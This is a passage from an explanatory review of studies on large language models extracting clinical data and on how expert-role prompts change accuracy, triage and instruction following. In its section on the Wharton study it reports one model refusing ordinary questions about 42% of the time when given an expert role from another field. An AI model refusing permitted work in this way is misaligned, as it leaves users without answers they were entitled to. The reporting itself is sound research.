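They then tried a prompt that named the seven most important fields, though emphasising a field gives no guidance on how to interpret an unclear sentence. Mean accuracy was 88.8% with this prompt and 87.0% with the general one. Scores varied by more than six points from report to report, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement.

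#### Yes/no questions and longer lists

Chen's prompts did explain how to interpret the notes. The study covered interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Twelve models answered ten yes/no questions about each of 100 patients, using only the patient's latest clinic note. Simple questions had worked badly on ten practice notes, so a physician refined the prompts until GPT-4o answered every question about them correctly. Under the final rules, for example, a patient taking either of two anti-scarring drugs counted as having the disease, and an emergency room visit did not count as a hospital admission.

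With these rules, gpt-oss-120b got 97.5% of the answers right and OpenAI's o1 got 97.3%. Three lung specialists averaged 96.2%, even though the reference was their own consensus, which would tend to raise their scores. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so well-specified yes/no extraction from a single note did not require a late-2026 frontier model.

Accuracy still depended on how the notes were worded. Nearly all the models were almost perfect at identifying whether the patient had sarcoidosis, which doctors usually confirm with a biopsy and record plainly. Accuracy was generally only 80–90% on whether breathing symptoms had worsened, the question most affected by contradictory notes. The specialists also disagreed more on that question.

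Chen also asked two of the models to choose among seven categories of lung disease. Accuracy was 91.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 88.0% for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 97.5% and 97.0% on the yes/no questions. Accuracy may have been lower partly because the models sometimes listed several possible diagnoses instead of choosing one. To score these lists, Chen counted any answer containing "unclassifiable" as that category.

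The number of options may not explain the whole difference. The yes/no average covers ten questions, some easy and some about treatment or symptoms, while the other figure comes from a single question about disease type. Chen also did not refine the longer prompt on practice notes. Both models identified all cases of sarcoidosis and idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a common scarring disease, without false positives, so a choice among seven categories is not always harder. These two groups had only 4 and 17 patients.

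### Results close to those of specialists

The best extraction result comes from *General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy*. Gemini 3 Pro extracted 45 variables from each of 50 simulated discharge summaries for patients with liver disease. It got 99.24% of the 2,250 values right and about 17 wrong. The system, HeLIX, required the model to reason in steps, use a fixed output format and verify the evidence for its answers. The model invented only two values. In the two errors that could have affected treatment, it gave the wrong cause for a disease with several contributing causes.

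The summaries were designed to be as complex and varied as real ones, but the task left out some of the hardest steps. Each patient had one document, so the model did not have to search a long record or compare accounts from different departments. Simulated text may also contain fewer accidental contradictions than notes that busy staff have copied and edited for years. HeLIX is therefore good evidence that a strong model can read a complex summary and fill in well-defined fields, but it provides little evidence on whether the model could find a patient's arrival time in a full hospital record.

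#### Metastatic breast cancer

Dickerson and colleagues used real records, including very long ones. They chose 100 patients at random from a Stanford database of people with breast cancer whose tumours had undergone genetic testing. Patients in this group have unusually complicated histories. The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identical prompts and passages, and specialist oncologists provided most of the reference answers. The best model's answers matched the reference for 99% of patients on whether the cancer had returned, 99% on hormone receptor status and 91% on stage.

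Treatment history was harder to extract. Patients had received a median of seven lines of therapy (successive drugs or combinations of drugs). Dickerson and colleagues compared lists of treatments by Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If two lists of seven share six items, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. The table shows the average similarity to the first oncologist's list.

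| | Cancer drugs | Exact lines of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Second oncologist | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Two best models | 0.91 and 0.90 | 0.77 and 0.73 |
| Research coordinators | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The models came close to the second oncologist in listing the drugs but were clearly worse at working out which drugs belonged to the same line of treatment and when a line ended. They still did much better than the research coordinators, who often do this work in practice. The choice of human comparison therefore matters a lot, because a model that falls short of a specialist can still improve on how a hospital currently collects its data.

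Several features of the study made the task easier. Dickerson and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each variable and decided in advance which documents to search. For the date of diagnosis, the program searched pathology reports before clinical notes. Many of the variables came from such reports, which usually state a result explicitly. A recurrence date also counted as correct if it was within 90 days of the expert's. The two best models met this standard for 90% and 96% of patients. With a 30-day limit, the first stayed at 90% and the second fell to 82%. A 90-day margin may be acceptable in a study of survival over several years, but it is too wide for the date a patient arrived at hospital.

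Dickerson and colleagues also repeated a survival analysis with the extracted data. Median survival was 78.2 months in the experts' data and in the data from each of the two best models, but a median can hide errors because it depends mainly on patients near the middle of the range. The estimated effect of hormone receptor status varied more. In the experts' data, patients with receptor-negative cancer had 1.86 times the risk of death (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.93). In the models' data, the ratios were 1.66 and 1.60, and both intervals included 1, the value for no difference in risk. The estimates did not differ significantly, but with 100 patients the test could have missed a real difference. A researcher who had only the models' data might have concluded that the effect was uncertain.

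### Counting patients in a table

Once extraction has produced a table, researchers still have to count and select patients. Klang, Sorin and colleagues tested nine models on this in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (*PLOS Digital Health*, May 2026). They made small tables from real emergency department visits, with 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns. One task was to count the rows that met a single condition, and the other, called filtering, was to count those that met several conditions, including at least one exclusion.

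The models answered directly, reasoned step by step or, in the filtering task only, wrote a short Python program that the researchers then ran. The table shows the filtering results for four of the models.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 77.4% | Nearly perfect |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 85.8% | Wrong output format in 98% of attempts |
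| Qwen 2.5 72B | 35.2% | 73.1% | Nearly perfect |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.9% | 35.8% | Nearly perfect |

Adding rows reduced accuracy much more than adding columns. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest. This suggests that the models had more trouble keeping an accurate count through a long list than understanding the conditions. Writing code avoids this problem because the model only has to translate the question into instructions, which the computer applies to every row. Even the small Qwen model did better with code than GPT-4o did by reasoning.

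These models are old by December 2026, and newer ones may count more reliably without help. Klang and colleagues also ran the code test only 50 times per model, compared with 1,250 for each other method. Code is still likely to do better on larger tables, since a correct program works as well on 25,000 rows as on 25.

Code can also handle calculations within one patient's record, such as finding the earliest of several arrival times or the number of days between two scans. The model must first extract the times and dates correctly. If it records a father's heart attack as the patient's own, a program that counts heart attack patients will include that patient.

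## What expert-role prompts do to accuracy

Several of the studies described so far, including those by Normand and Matheson and their colleagues, gave the model a role in every prompt, so they could not measure the role's effect. Other researchers have tested it directly.

In early tests, hand-written role-play prompts could raise GPT-3.5's scores on reasoning problems without any worked examples. *mimeo* (2026), a study of instructions compiled from experts' published work, links this gain to the step-by-step reasoning such prompts can elicit. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) then tested 162 roles on four families of models with 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role did not reliably improve accuracy, and its effects were small and hard to predict. A later comparison of nine models on 27 tasks was somewhat more favourable. Expert roles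 usually helped or made no significant difference, but the models were also highly sensitive to irrelevant details in the description of the expert.

### Hard questions outside medicine

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study published in December 2025, tested models on two sets of harder questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. People with a PhD in the relevant field answer about 65% of them correctly, while skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access answer only 34% correctly. The second set was 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, each with ten answer options.

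The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Basil and colleagues wrote twelve prompts: a baseline, eight that gave the model the role of a "world-class" expert in fields from physics to history, and three that gave it the role of someone who knows little (a layperson, a young child and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese"). Every prompt, including the baseline, came with the same instruction calling the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the test measured what an expert role added to that description.

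Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt, which makes 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA. The repetition evens out random variation between runs but doesn't add questions, and the confidence intervals that Basil and colleagues give for two of the roles are about 12 and 14 percentage points wide. A role could therefore change one model's accuracy by a few points without the change being statistically significant.

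On GPQA, no expert role reliably improved any model. The only significant gain came from the young-child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points. Basil and colleagues regard this as a quirk of the model, and with so many combinations of role and model, a few significant differences would arise by chance. All three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's. Across the study, the toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine.

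The results on MMLU-Pro were similar. For five of the six models, no expert role significantly improved accuracy, and nine differences were significantly negative. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did modestly better with all five of the expert roles reported for it. The engineering expert, for example, raised its accuracy by 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 14.8. All five comparisons use the same questions and baseline answers, so a baseline that came out low by chance would produce all five gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model from the same family, showed no significant gain.

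#### Matching the expert to the question

Basil and colleagues tested whether an expert role helps more when it matches the question's field, such as a physics expert for a physics question. They compared experts from that field, a neighbouring field and an unrelated one. On GPQA, even the matching experts did not significantly improve on the baseline.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the role of an expert in another field, it often declined to answer, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. It did so in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question, or 42%. A clinical service that uses the same specialist role for every question could get such refusals, although Basil and colleagues describe them for only one of their six models.

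Roles also had large effects on some individual questions, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. A user who tests a role on a handful of questions can therefore easily see an improvement that would disappear over a few hundred.

None of the questions was about patient care, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. The study is good evidence about hard factual questions with one correct answer, but provides little evidence about giving advice or extracting data from records, where a role might affect which details the model looks for or how cautious it is.

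### Medical questions and a newer model

A similar test with medical questions came in September 2026. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to evaluate 503 professional profiles published by the company K-Dense. A typical profile is about 2,500 words long and describes how members of a profession frame problems, which tools they use and which mistakes they guard against.

Kassis tested the model on 400 questions from MedXpertQA, an expert-level medical benchmark, under five prompts. The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant". A second prompt used only the profile's opening sentence, which names the profession and sometimes its subfields, and a third used the whole profile. The other two were controls of similar length to the profile, one a general guide to scientific rigour and the other the profile of an unrelated profession.

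Neither expert-role prompt showed any sign of improving accuracy. The model answered 66.8% of the questions correctly with the baseline prompt, 65.2% with the one-sentence role and 64.5% with the full profile. The gap between the baseline and the one-sentence role is only about six questions, and the model answered each question once per prompt, so chance could easily explain it. The evidence that the full profile lowered accuracy is also weak, because the confidence interval for its difference from the baseline excludes zero only under a method that treats questions about the same body system as related.

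Some specialised fields had no expert profile, so a question about blood disease, for example, went to a general internist. Poor matching probably doesn't explain the result, because the pattern was the same across all nine sets of science questions. On average the full profile scored 0.6 points below the baseline and 0.5 points below the one-sentence role, so the one-sentence role scored about 0.1 points below the baseline. The full profiles also made each answer 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive. Kassis works for K-Dense, which would have gained from a better result, so the company's interest is no reason to doubt this one.

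A technical fault in the study could also have been mistaken for a benefit of expertise. On one set of graduate-level questions, errors at the service that ran the model caused 27.9% of baseline requests to fail at first, compared with 14.3% with the one-sentence role and 1.2% with the full profile. If Kassis had counted these failures as wrong answers, the profile would have appeared to raise accuracy from 54.0% to 71.6%. After repeated attempts recovered nearly all the missing answers, accuracy was 71.4% at baseline and 72.2% with the profile. The two long control prompts prevented failures just as well, so the profile's medical or scientific content did not explain its lower failure rate.

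As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested expert roles on clinical questions with GPT-6, the Claude 5 models or Gemini 4. The closest model tested is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored well below GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional.

### Deciding how urgently a patient needs care

Roles had much larger effects in a study of triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models tuned for medicine: four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and MedGemma-27B. The models chose whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care.

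The emergency cases were 1,466 real patients seen at a city hospital for a suspected stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Abdullahi and colleagues added 201 cases of the kind usually handled in primary care to cover less urgent problems. They varied only one sentence of the prompt, which told the model it was an emergency physician, an emergency nurse or a helpful assistant. A further condition assigned no role, which gave the study a true baseline.

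In the emergency cases, the two medical roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the models' calibration error fell by about 20 points. In primary care, the same roles often made the models worse.

In their abstract, Abdullahi and colleagues call the primary-care losses "comparable" to the 20-point gains in the emergency cases, but in their results section they report a loss of accuracy of about 10 points. They also report a 20-point fall in primary care for some of the smaller models, but this was in consistency, a measure of how often the model's written answer is the option it had rated most probable. Accuracy in primary care therefore probably dropped by about half as much as it rose in the emergency cases.

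#### The net effect

Abdullahi and colleagues report a modest net improvement across all cases. But if every case counts equally, a gain of 20 points on 1,466 patients and a loss of 10 points on 201 would average out to a gain of about 16 points, which isn't modest. If the two settings were weighted equally, the average gain would be 5 points. Alternatively, 20 points may be the gain for the models that benefited most rather than the typical gain, which would fit the abstract's phrase "up to". Either way, the overall average depends mainly on the mix of patients and is of little use to a clinic with a different mix.

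The medical roles also made the models choose "emergency" more often, by as much as 21 percentage points in one model. This tends to raise accuracy when most patients need emergency care and lower it when most do not. A model can gain accuracy on urgent cases this way without getting any better at telling them apart from the rest, so that gain would be a poor measure of skill.

Both roles that Abdullahi and colleagues tested came from the emergency department, and they did not test a family doctor role, so the losses in primary care don't show that medical roles in general are harmful there. Their result is closer to the Wharton study's result for mismatched experts, although here the role didn't match the setting.

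Adding a temperament to the role had inconsistent effects. Abdullahi and colleagues described the emergency physician as either bold or cautious. With the cautious description, HuatuoGPT-72B sent more patients to emergency care than with the bold one (72% against 69%), but MedGemma sent slightly fewer (85% against 87%). Describing the physician as cautious therefore does not reliably make a model err on the side of safety.

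#### What clinicians preferred

Three clinicians, who also co-wrote the study, compared pairs of answers without knowing which one the model had written in a medical role. Two were senior doctors with more than ten years' practice, and one had recently graduated. Some pairs responded to patients' questions that invited unsafe replies, such as requests for a diagnosis the model could not responsibly make. The others explained triage decisions.

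On the safety questions, clinicians preferred the medical role's answer 77.5% of the time when they were at least 50% confident in their choice, and 83.0% of the time when they were at least 70% confident. On the triage explanations, the shares were lower, at 59.2% and 65.5%, and Abdullahi and colleagues class 95.9% of these judgements as low-confidence. Clinicians agreed moderately on the safety answers (average kappa 0.43), but this figure comes from only 16 answers.

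Abdullahi and colleagues picked pairs in which three language models had unanimously ranked the same answer first, so the differences were probably easier to see than in a typical pair. The models had favoured the non-medical role in half of these pairs, so a clinician who always agreed with them would have chosen the medical role half the time. The clinicians chose it more often than that, which suggests that they preferred the medical answers even in some cases where the models did not.

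These preferences concern how safe and useful an answer seemed, so they can't show that it was correct. A medical role also did not improve every kind of answer. When patients asked the model to act as an unlicensed practitioner, the model judges rated HuatuoGPT-70B safer and more helpful with no role than with the role of emergency physician.

### Locating the origin of a seizure

The largest gain from a specialist role on a diagnostic task comes from a study of epilepsy, *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models 1,269 descriptions of seizures and asked which of seven brain regions each seizure had started in. Repeated chewing or lip-smacking, for example, points to the temporal lobe. The reference answer was the region surgeons had removed, provided the patient then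 had no seizures for at least a year.

Figures in an earlier version of the study, *SemioLLM* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2024), show that about half of the descriptions given to the models were only one or two words long. The task therefore tests whether a model knows which signs go with which region more than whether it can interpret a patient's full account.

Dani and colleagues tested four roles on GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B. The prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant, a medical assistant, a neurologist or an expert epileptologist (a doctor who specialises in epilepsy). Compared with the AI assistant role, the expert epileptologist role raised the F1 score by 13.68% for GPT-4 and by 4.47% for Mixtral.

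#### Points or relative gains

Dani and colleagues do not state whether these percentages are points on the F1 scale or increases relative to the starting score, but other figures indicate that they are points. In the same passage, they report that GPT-4's confidence rose by 9%. The 2024 version gives the underlying values as 0.33 and 0.42, which is an increase of 9 points, or 27% in relative terms.

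The F1 scores also fit a gain of 13.7 points better than a relative gain of 13.7%. GPT-4 scored 52.3 in the study's main test without worked examples. If that prompt already contained the expert role, a gain of 13.7 points means GPT-4 scored about 38.6 as an AI assistant. A relative gain of 13.7% would put the AI assistant at 46.0, well above the 39.5 that GPT-4 scored as a "neuroscientist" (the 2024 version's name for the third role). That would contradict the finding that more specialised roles did better.

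If the starting score was 38.6, GPT-4 prompted as an AI assistant would have barely beaten a program that always names the most common region, which scores 38.2. With the expert role, it would have done slightly better than the two epilepsy clinicians in the study, who scored 48.8 and 46.8 on a sample of 81 descriptions. Such a large gain from one phrase suggests that GPT-4 already had much of the relevant knowledge and that the other prompts failed to bring it out.

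Dani and colleagues describe a steady improvement as the role became more specialised, but GPT-4's improvement looks more like a single jump at the last step, from neuroscientist to epilepsy expert. The neuroscientist role scored 39.5, only about a point above the estimated baseline. Confidence followed the same pattern, at 0.33 for the AI assistant, 0.31 for the medical assistant, 0.32 for the neuroscientist and 0.42 for the epilepsy expert. A researcher who tested only the neuroscientist role might have concluded that roles have almost no effect.

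Confidence here means how strongly the model concentrated its probabilities on a few regions. Mixtral's confidence also rose, from 0.38 to 0.46. Greater confidence is useful only if accuracy rises with it, and the published results for the roles include F1 and confidence but not calibration.

The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023 and Mixtral from the same year, so the result does not show that a late-2026 model needs the phrase "expert epileptologist". The comparison also lacks a prompt with no role, so part of the gain could be because the "AI assistant" prompt lowered accuracy.

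### Ratings of written answers

Written advice has no single correct answer, so testers usually rely on ratings. For *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues collected 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each one under four conditions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy, depth of expertise, safety and clarity.

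Xiao and colleagues compared four conditions. One had no role, one had a general expert role, and two picked a detailed role from a library of 38. In the better of these two, a search program proposed several roles and a second language model chose the most suitable. This raised the average rating for the medical questions from 4.39 to 4.46 on a five-point scale. The difference was statistically strong but small.

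Across all six fields, the answers without a role had the highest average rating, 4.390, compared with 4.382 for the better role-selection method. Ratings for individual qualities differed more than these overall averages.

| Quality (rated 1 to 5, all fields) | No role | General expert | Selected role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
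| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |

The selected roles made answers seem more expert and safer but less clear, and hardly changed accuracy. Answers without a role were the clearest in every field, including medicine. A plain expert role, which is what most users type, slightly lowered the safety rating.

Using a selected role raised the average rating for advice from 4.38 to 4.40 but lowered the rating for explanations from 4.44 to 4.32. When a model answers as a cardiologist, its extra warnings may help someone with chest pain who asks whether to worry, but they may get in the way for a student who asks how a drug works.

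The ratings may be unreliable because a language model assigned them and no doctor checked the medical answers. The selected roles also produced considerably longer answers. Language models tend to rate longer answers higher, so part of the gain in depth may come from length rather than quality.

#### Roles and exact instructions

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, then wrote versions of each with and without the role. Most of the tasks were not medical, but one asked for a short hospital guideline on heart failure, with the model in the role of cardiologist.

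The effect of an expert role varied even among recent models. A language model graded the answers against lists of criteria. With a role, the score for correct statements about the subject rose by 4.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash but fell by 4.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score for depth of expertise rose by 7.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and was nearly unchanged for Claude.

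Adding a role made all eight models in the study worse at following exact instructions, reducing compliance by 17 to 30 points. Ji and colleagues tested this with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit, a forbidden keyword or an answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read. The result matters for clinical feature extraction, where software has to read the model's answers and may lose an entry in the wrong format. The drop may be a different size there, because the study used open-ended conversations and some of its requirements were artificial, such as writing a medical guideline without commas.

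Ji and colleagues also conclude that roles lead models to add unsupported details, such as invented references, but they measured only a small effect. The score for avoiding such details changed by between −2.5 and +0.9 points, and it improved slightly for GPT-5.4.

### Roles that also set priorities

Many role prompts add a description to the job title, such as a busy or careful doctor, which indicates what the model should prioritise. Harada (2026), in *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning*, separated two such elements by describing an emergency clinician who was either busy or had plenty of time, and who prioritised either safety or efficiency.

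GPT-5.2 Pro worked through 28 invented emergency cases in Japanese, twice under each of the four combinations, for 224 runs in total. In four of the cases, an action that looked efficient was dangerous unless the doctor first ruled something out. For example, one patient with chest pain might have had a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, in which case anti-clotting drugs could cause fatal bleeding.

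| Clinician in the prompt | Average number of tests proposed | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Dangerous actions in the trap cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, safety first | 3.38 | 100% | 0 of 8 |
| Busy, efficiency first | 1.95 | 89.3% | 8 of 8 |
| Unhurried, safety first | 4.32 | 100% | 0 of 8 |
| Unhurried, efficiency first | 3.00 | 92.9% | 0 of 8 |

The model took the dangerous action every time it was prompted to act as a busy, efficient clinician, and never in any of the other roles. Its five suggested diagnoses included the correct one in all 224 runs. The dangerous action was therefore an error in applying knowledge, because the model proposed treatment in an unsafe order even though it had listed the right condition. A test of diagnosis alone would have missed these errors.

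Prompts that put safety first also produced better advice for patients whom the model would have sent home. The warnings and follow-up instructions averaged 4.5 on a five-point scale for specificity, compared with 2.6 for the efficiency prompts.

The eight dangerous runs come from only four cases, each run twice, so they are weaker evidence than eight separate patients would be. Harada wrote the cases and was the only person to score the quality of the advice and the severity of the errors. But the rules for what counted as dangerous were fixed beforehand, and the difference between eight out of eight and none out of 24 is too large for lenient scoring to explain.

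Harada's study had no condition without a role, so it can't show whether assigning the role of emergency clinician helped. It does show that the priorities attached to a role can matter a great deal, even for a model as strong as GPT-5.2 Pro. An instruction to favour efficiency would probably have an effect without any role, but Harada did not test that.

### Results by task

The table lists the main comparisons. Changes are in percentage points or points on a 100-point scale unless it gives another measure.

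| Study | Task | Model | Measure | Effect of the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Factual questions | Four model families | Accuracy | No reliable gain |
| Basil and colleagues | Graduate-level questions, none clinical | Six models from 2024 and 2025 | Accuracy | No reliable gain from experts, except modest gains for Gemini 2.0 Flash on one set; frequent losses from low-knowledge roles |
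| Kassis | Expert-level medical questions | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy | −1.6 with one sentence; about −2 with a full profile |
| Abdullahi and colleagues | Triage, emergency cases | Five open medical models | Accuracy | About +20 |
| Abdullahi and colleagues | Triage, primary-care cases | The same five models | Accuracy | About −10 |
| Dani and colleagues | Locating the origin of a seizure | GPT-4 (2023) | F1 | +13.7, compared with "AI assistant" |
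| Dani and colleagues | Locating the origin of a seizure | Mixtral-8x7B (2023) | F1 | +4.5, compared with "AI assistant" |
| Xiao and colleagues | Open-ended medical questions | GPT-4o mini | Quality, rated 1 to 5 by a model | From 4.39 to 4.46 |
| Ji and colleagues | General requests | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6; Gemini 3 Flash | Correct statements, judged by a model | +4.5; −4.6; +1.6 |
| Ji and colleagues | General requests | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6; Gemini 3 Flash | Compliance with exact instructions | −20.1; −17.0; −29.3 |
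| Harada | Invented emergency cases | GPT-5.2 Pro | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 89.3% to 100%, depending on the priorities in the role; no test without a role |

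## Why a role prompt usually adds little

A role prompt only adds words to the model's input, so it can only make some answers more likely and others less. It doesn't change the model's weights or the patient's record. For their seizure task, Dani and colleagues write the model's output as L(r | S, P, Q, I), the likelihood of brain region r given the seizure description S, the role P, the question Q and the answer format I. Replacing "AI assistant" with "expert epileptologist" changes only P.

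In most tests, expert roles hardly changed accuracy. They could still help, because a model sometimes fails to produce a fact that it contains. There are four plausible explanations for this small effect, and more than one may be true.

### No missing fact and no field definition

The prompt "You are an expert cardiologist" contains no medical facts, so if a model never learned which gene causes a rare syndrome, the prompt can't supply that information.

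The role prompt doesn't define any fields either. Suppose a record shows that an ambulance reached the hospital at 14:02, a clerk registered the patient at 14:06, a nurse assessed him at 14:11 and a doctor saw him at 14:25. Telling the model it is a cardiologist doesn't tell it which of these is the arrival time. A registry might want the earliest, but even a real cardiologist wouldn't know that without reading its rules.

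A one-sentence role lacks these things, which may explain the small gains, but that is only an inference. To test it, researchers would have to extract the same fields with a role, with a definition, with both and with neither. Matheson and colleagues included both in every prompt, and the models still got the arrival time right for only 20% of patients, so even a definition is not always enough.

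This explanation also doesn't cover errors where the model has the fact but misapplies it, or has the definition but misreads the record. In these cases nothing is missing from the prompt, and a role could in principle help.

### Training that already favours expert answers

Pre-training text comes from both experts and laypeople, so after pre-training, a prompt that names an expert could make a well-informed answer more likely. Post-training then rewards good answers whether or not the prompt mentions an expert, so the finished model may already answer as much like an expert as it can.

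This is a conjecture. It fits the larger gains in some older models, such as GPT-3.5 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and the lack of any gain in Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2026. But those tests also used different tasks, and a model's age doesn't predict the results well. Basil and colleagues found no reliable gain from expert roles in GPT-4o, which came out only six months after that version of GPT-4. The medical models in the triage study are newer than both, and roles changed their accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

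A better test would compare a model before and after post-training, with and without a role. *Represented but misread* (2026) made a similar comparison, but instead of a role, the prompt stated a base rate, which is how common an answer is. With one wording, stating the base rate multiplied Gemma 3 4B's odds for an answer by about 1.2 before post-training and by about 270 afterwards. The post-trained versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 also shifted more than their base versions. Post-training therefore doesn't generally make models less responsive to the prompt. The explanation could still be right about roles, because a base rate gives the model new information and an expert role may not.

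### A greater willingness to choose one answer

As the triage study suggested, a role can make a model give one answer more often without making it better at recognising when that answer is right. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes this difference with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. The theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart and their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before giving a particular answer. Rewarding people for one answer shifts their criterion, while blurring the images they are judging makes them worse at telling the cases apart.

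The theory calls the first ability "sensitivity". To avoid confusion with the share of true positives found, it is called discrimination here.

In an invented example, a model labels each patient's case as an emergency or not. Adding a role to the prompt makes it answer "emergency" more often, both for real emergencies and for other cases.

| | Without the role | With the role |
|---|---|---|
| True emergencies called "emergency" (sensitivity) | 70% | 90% |
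| Other cases called "emergency" | 20% | 40% |
| Other cases correctly left unmarked (specificity) | 80% | 60% |
| Sensitivity plus specificity | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy if 95% of patients are emergencies | 70.5% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy if 10% of patients are emergencies | 79% | 63% |

The first accuracy figure is 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 80%, and the others are calculated the same way. If p is the share of patients who are emergencies, the role changes accuracy by 20 × (2p − 1) percentage points. Accuracy rises by 18 points when p is 0.95, stays the same when p is 0.5 and falls by 16 points when p is 0.1. The same change in behaviour can therefore make the model look more expert in a stroke unit and less competent in a family practice.

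An unchanged sum of sensitivity and specificity only roughly indicates that discrimination has not changed. The theory's usual measure of discrimination, d′, is based on the assumption that the evidence follows a bell curve in each group, and it would rise here from about 1.37 to 1.53. Under that assumption, changing only the criterion would have raised "emergency" calls among the other cases to about 47%, not 40%.

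Experiments show that a model's criterion can move with little change in discrimination. In *Represented but misread*, attempts to bias the models' answers mainly moved the criterion and left discrimination roughly unchanged. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models decide whether a situation calls for action, and found that directly altering their internal activity moved the criterion without significantly changing discrimination. But *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that changing the temperature setting affects both, so researchers can't assume that an untested intervention moves only the criterion. None of these experiments tested medical roles.

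#### How well this fits the triage study

The results of Abdullahi and colleagues closely resemble the invented example. Medical roles led to more "emergency" answers, higher accuracy in emergency cases and lower accuracy in primary care. They also raised the ratio of errors that overstate urgency to errors that understate it, by as much as 0.76. In the invented example, this ratio rises from about 0.04 to 0.21 when 95% of patients are emergencies.

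A shifted criterion is therefore the simplest explanation, but the study does not prove it, because it does not report sensitivity and specificity for each role. Discrimination might also have improved, since the gain of about 20 points in the emergency cases was larger than the loss of about 10 in primary care.

The accuracy loss in primary care may also understate the number of new false alarms. Suppose a patient needs routine care, and the model recommends staying home without the role prompt but emergency care with it. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy stays the same even though the role has caused a false alarm.

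Abdullahi and colleagues computed the probability of each option to measure calibration. They could use the same probabilities to check whether the roles improved discrimination.

### Gains and losses that cancel

In the tests by Basil and colleagues, gains on some questions mostly offset losses on others. Suppose a role prompt changes a model's answers to 120 of 1,000 questions. If 55 answers go from wrong to right, 52 go from right to wrong, and 13 go from one wrong answer to another, accuracy rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

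The cancelling has been observed, but its cause is conjecture. When a model assigns almost equal probability to two answers, any change in wording may be enough to change which one it gives. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, cites research in which trivial changes, such as different option labels, could alter a model's answers more than 70% of the time.

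If a role works in the same way, an irrelevant sentence of similar length should change about as many answers. Testers can check this by counting the answers that change in each direction, instead of reporting only overall accuracy. The counts would also help distinguish random changes from a shifted criterion, which would move most changed answers towards the same option.

### Switching off role-sensitive neurons

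Accuracy scores alone can't show whether a role changes how a model reaches its answers, so Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal workings in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*.

Researchers first compared accuracy on three sets of medical examination questions, using Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The role prompts described seven kinds of doctor or trainee, including a medical student, a surgeon and an expert doctor. One control prompt contained only a request for the best answer, and another added an irrelevant sentence such as "This is a sentence." Compared with the controls, roles changed accuracy by less than two points on two of the question sets and hardly at all on the third.

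Prompting a model with a more senior role did not reliably improve its accuracy. On 1,273 licensing-style questions, GPT-4o answered 80.2% correctly when prompted as a medical student and 78.2% as an expert doctor. With the same change of role, Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 72.3% to 70.7%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 89.4% to 89.8%.

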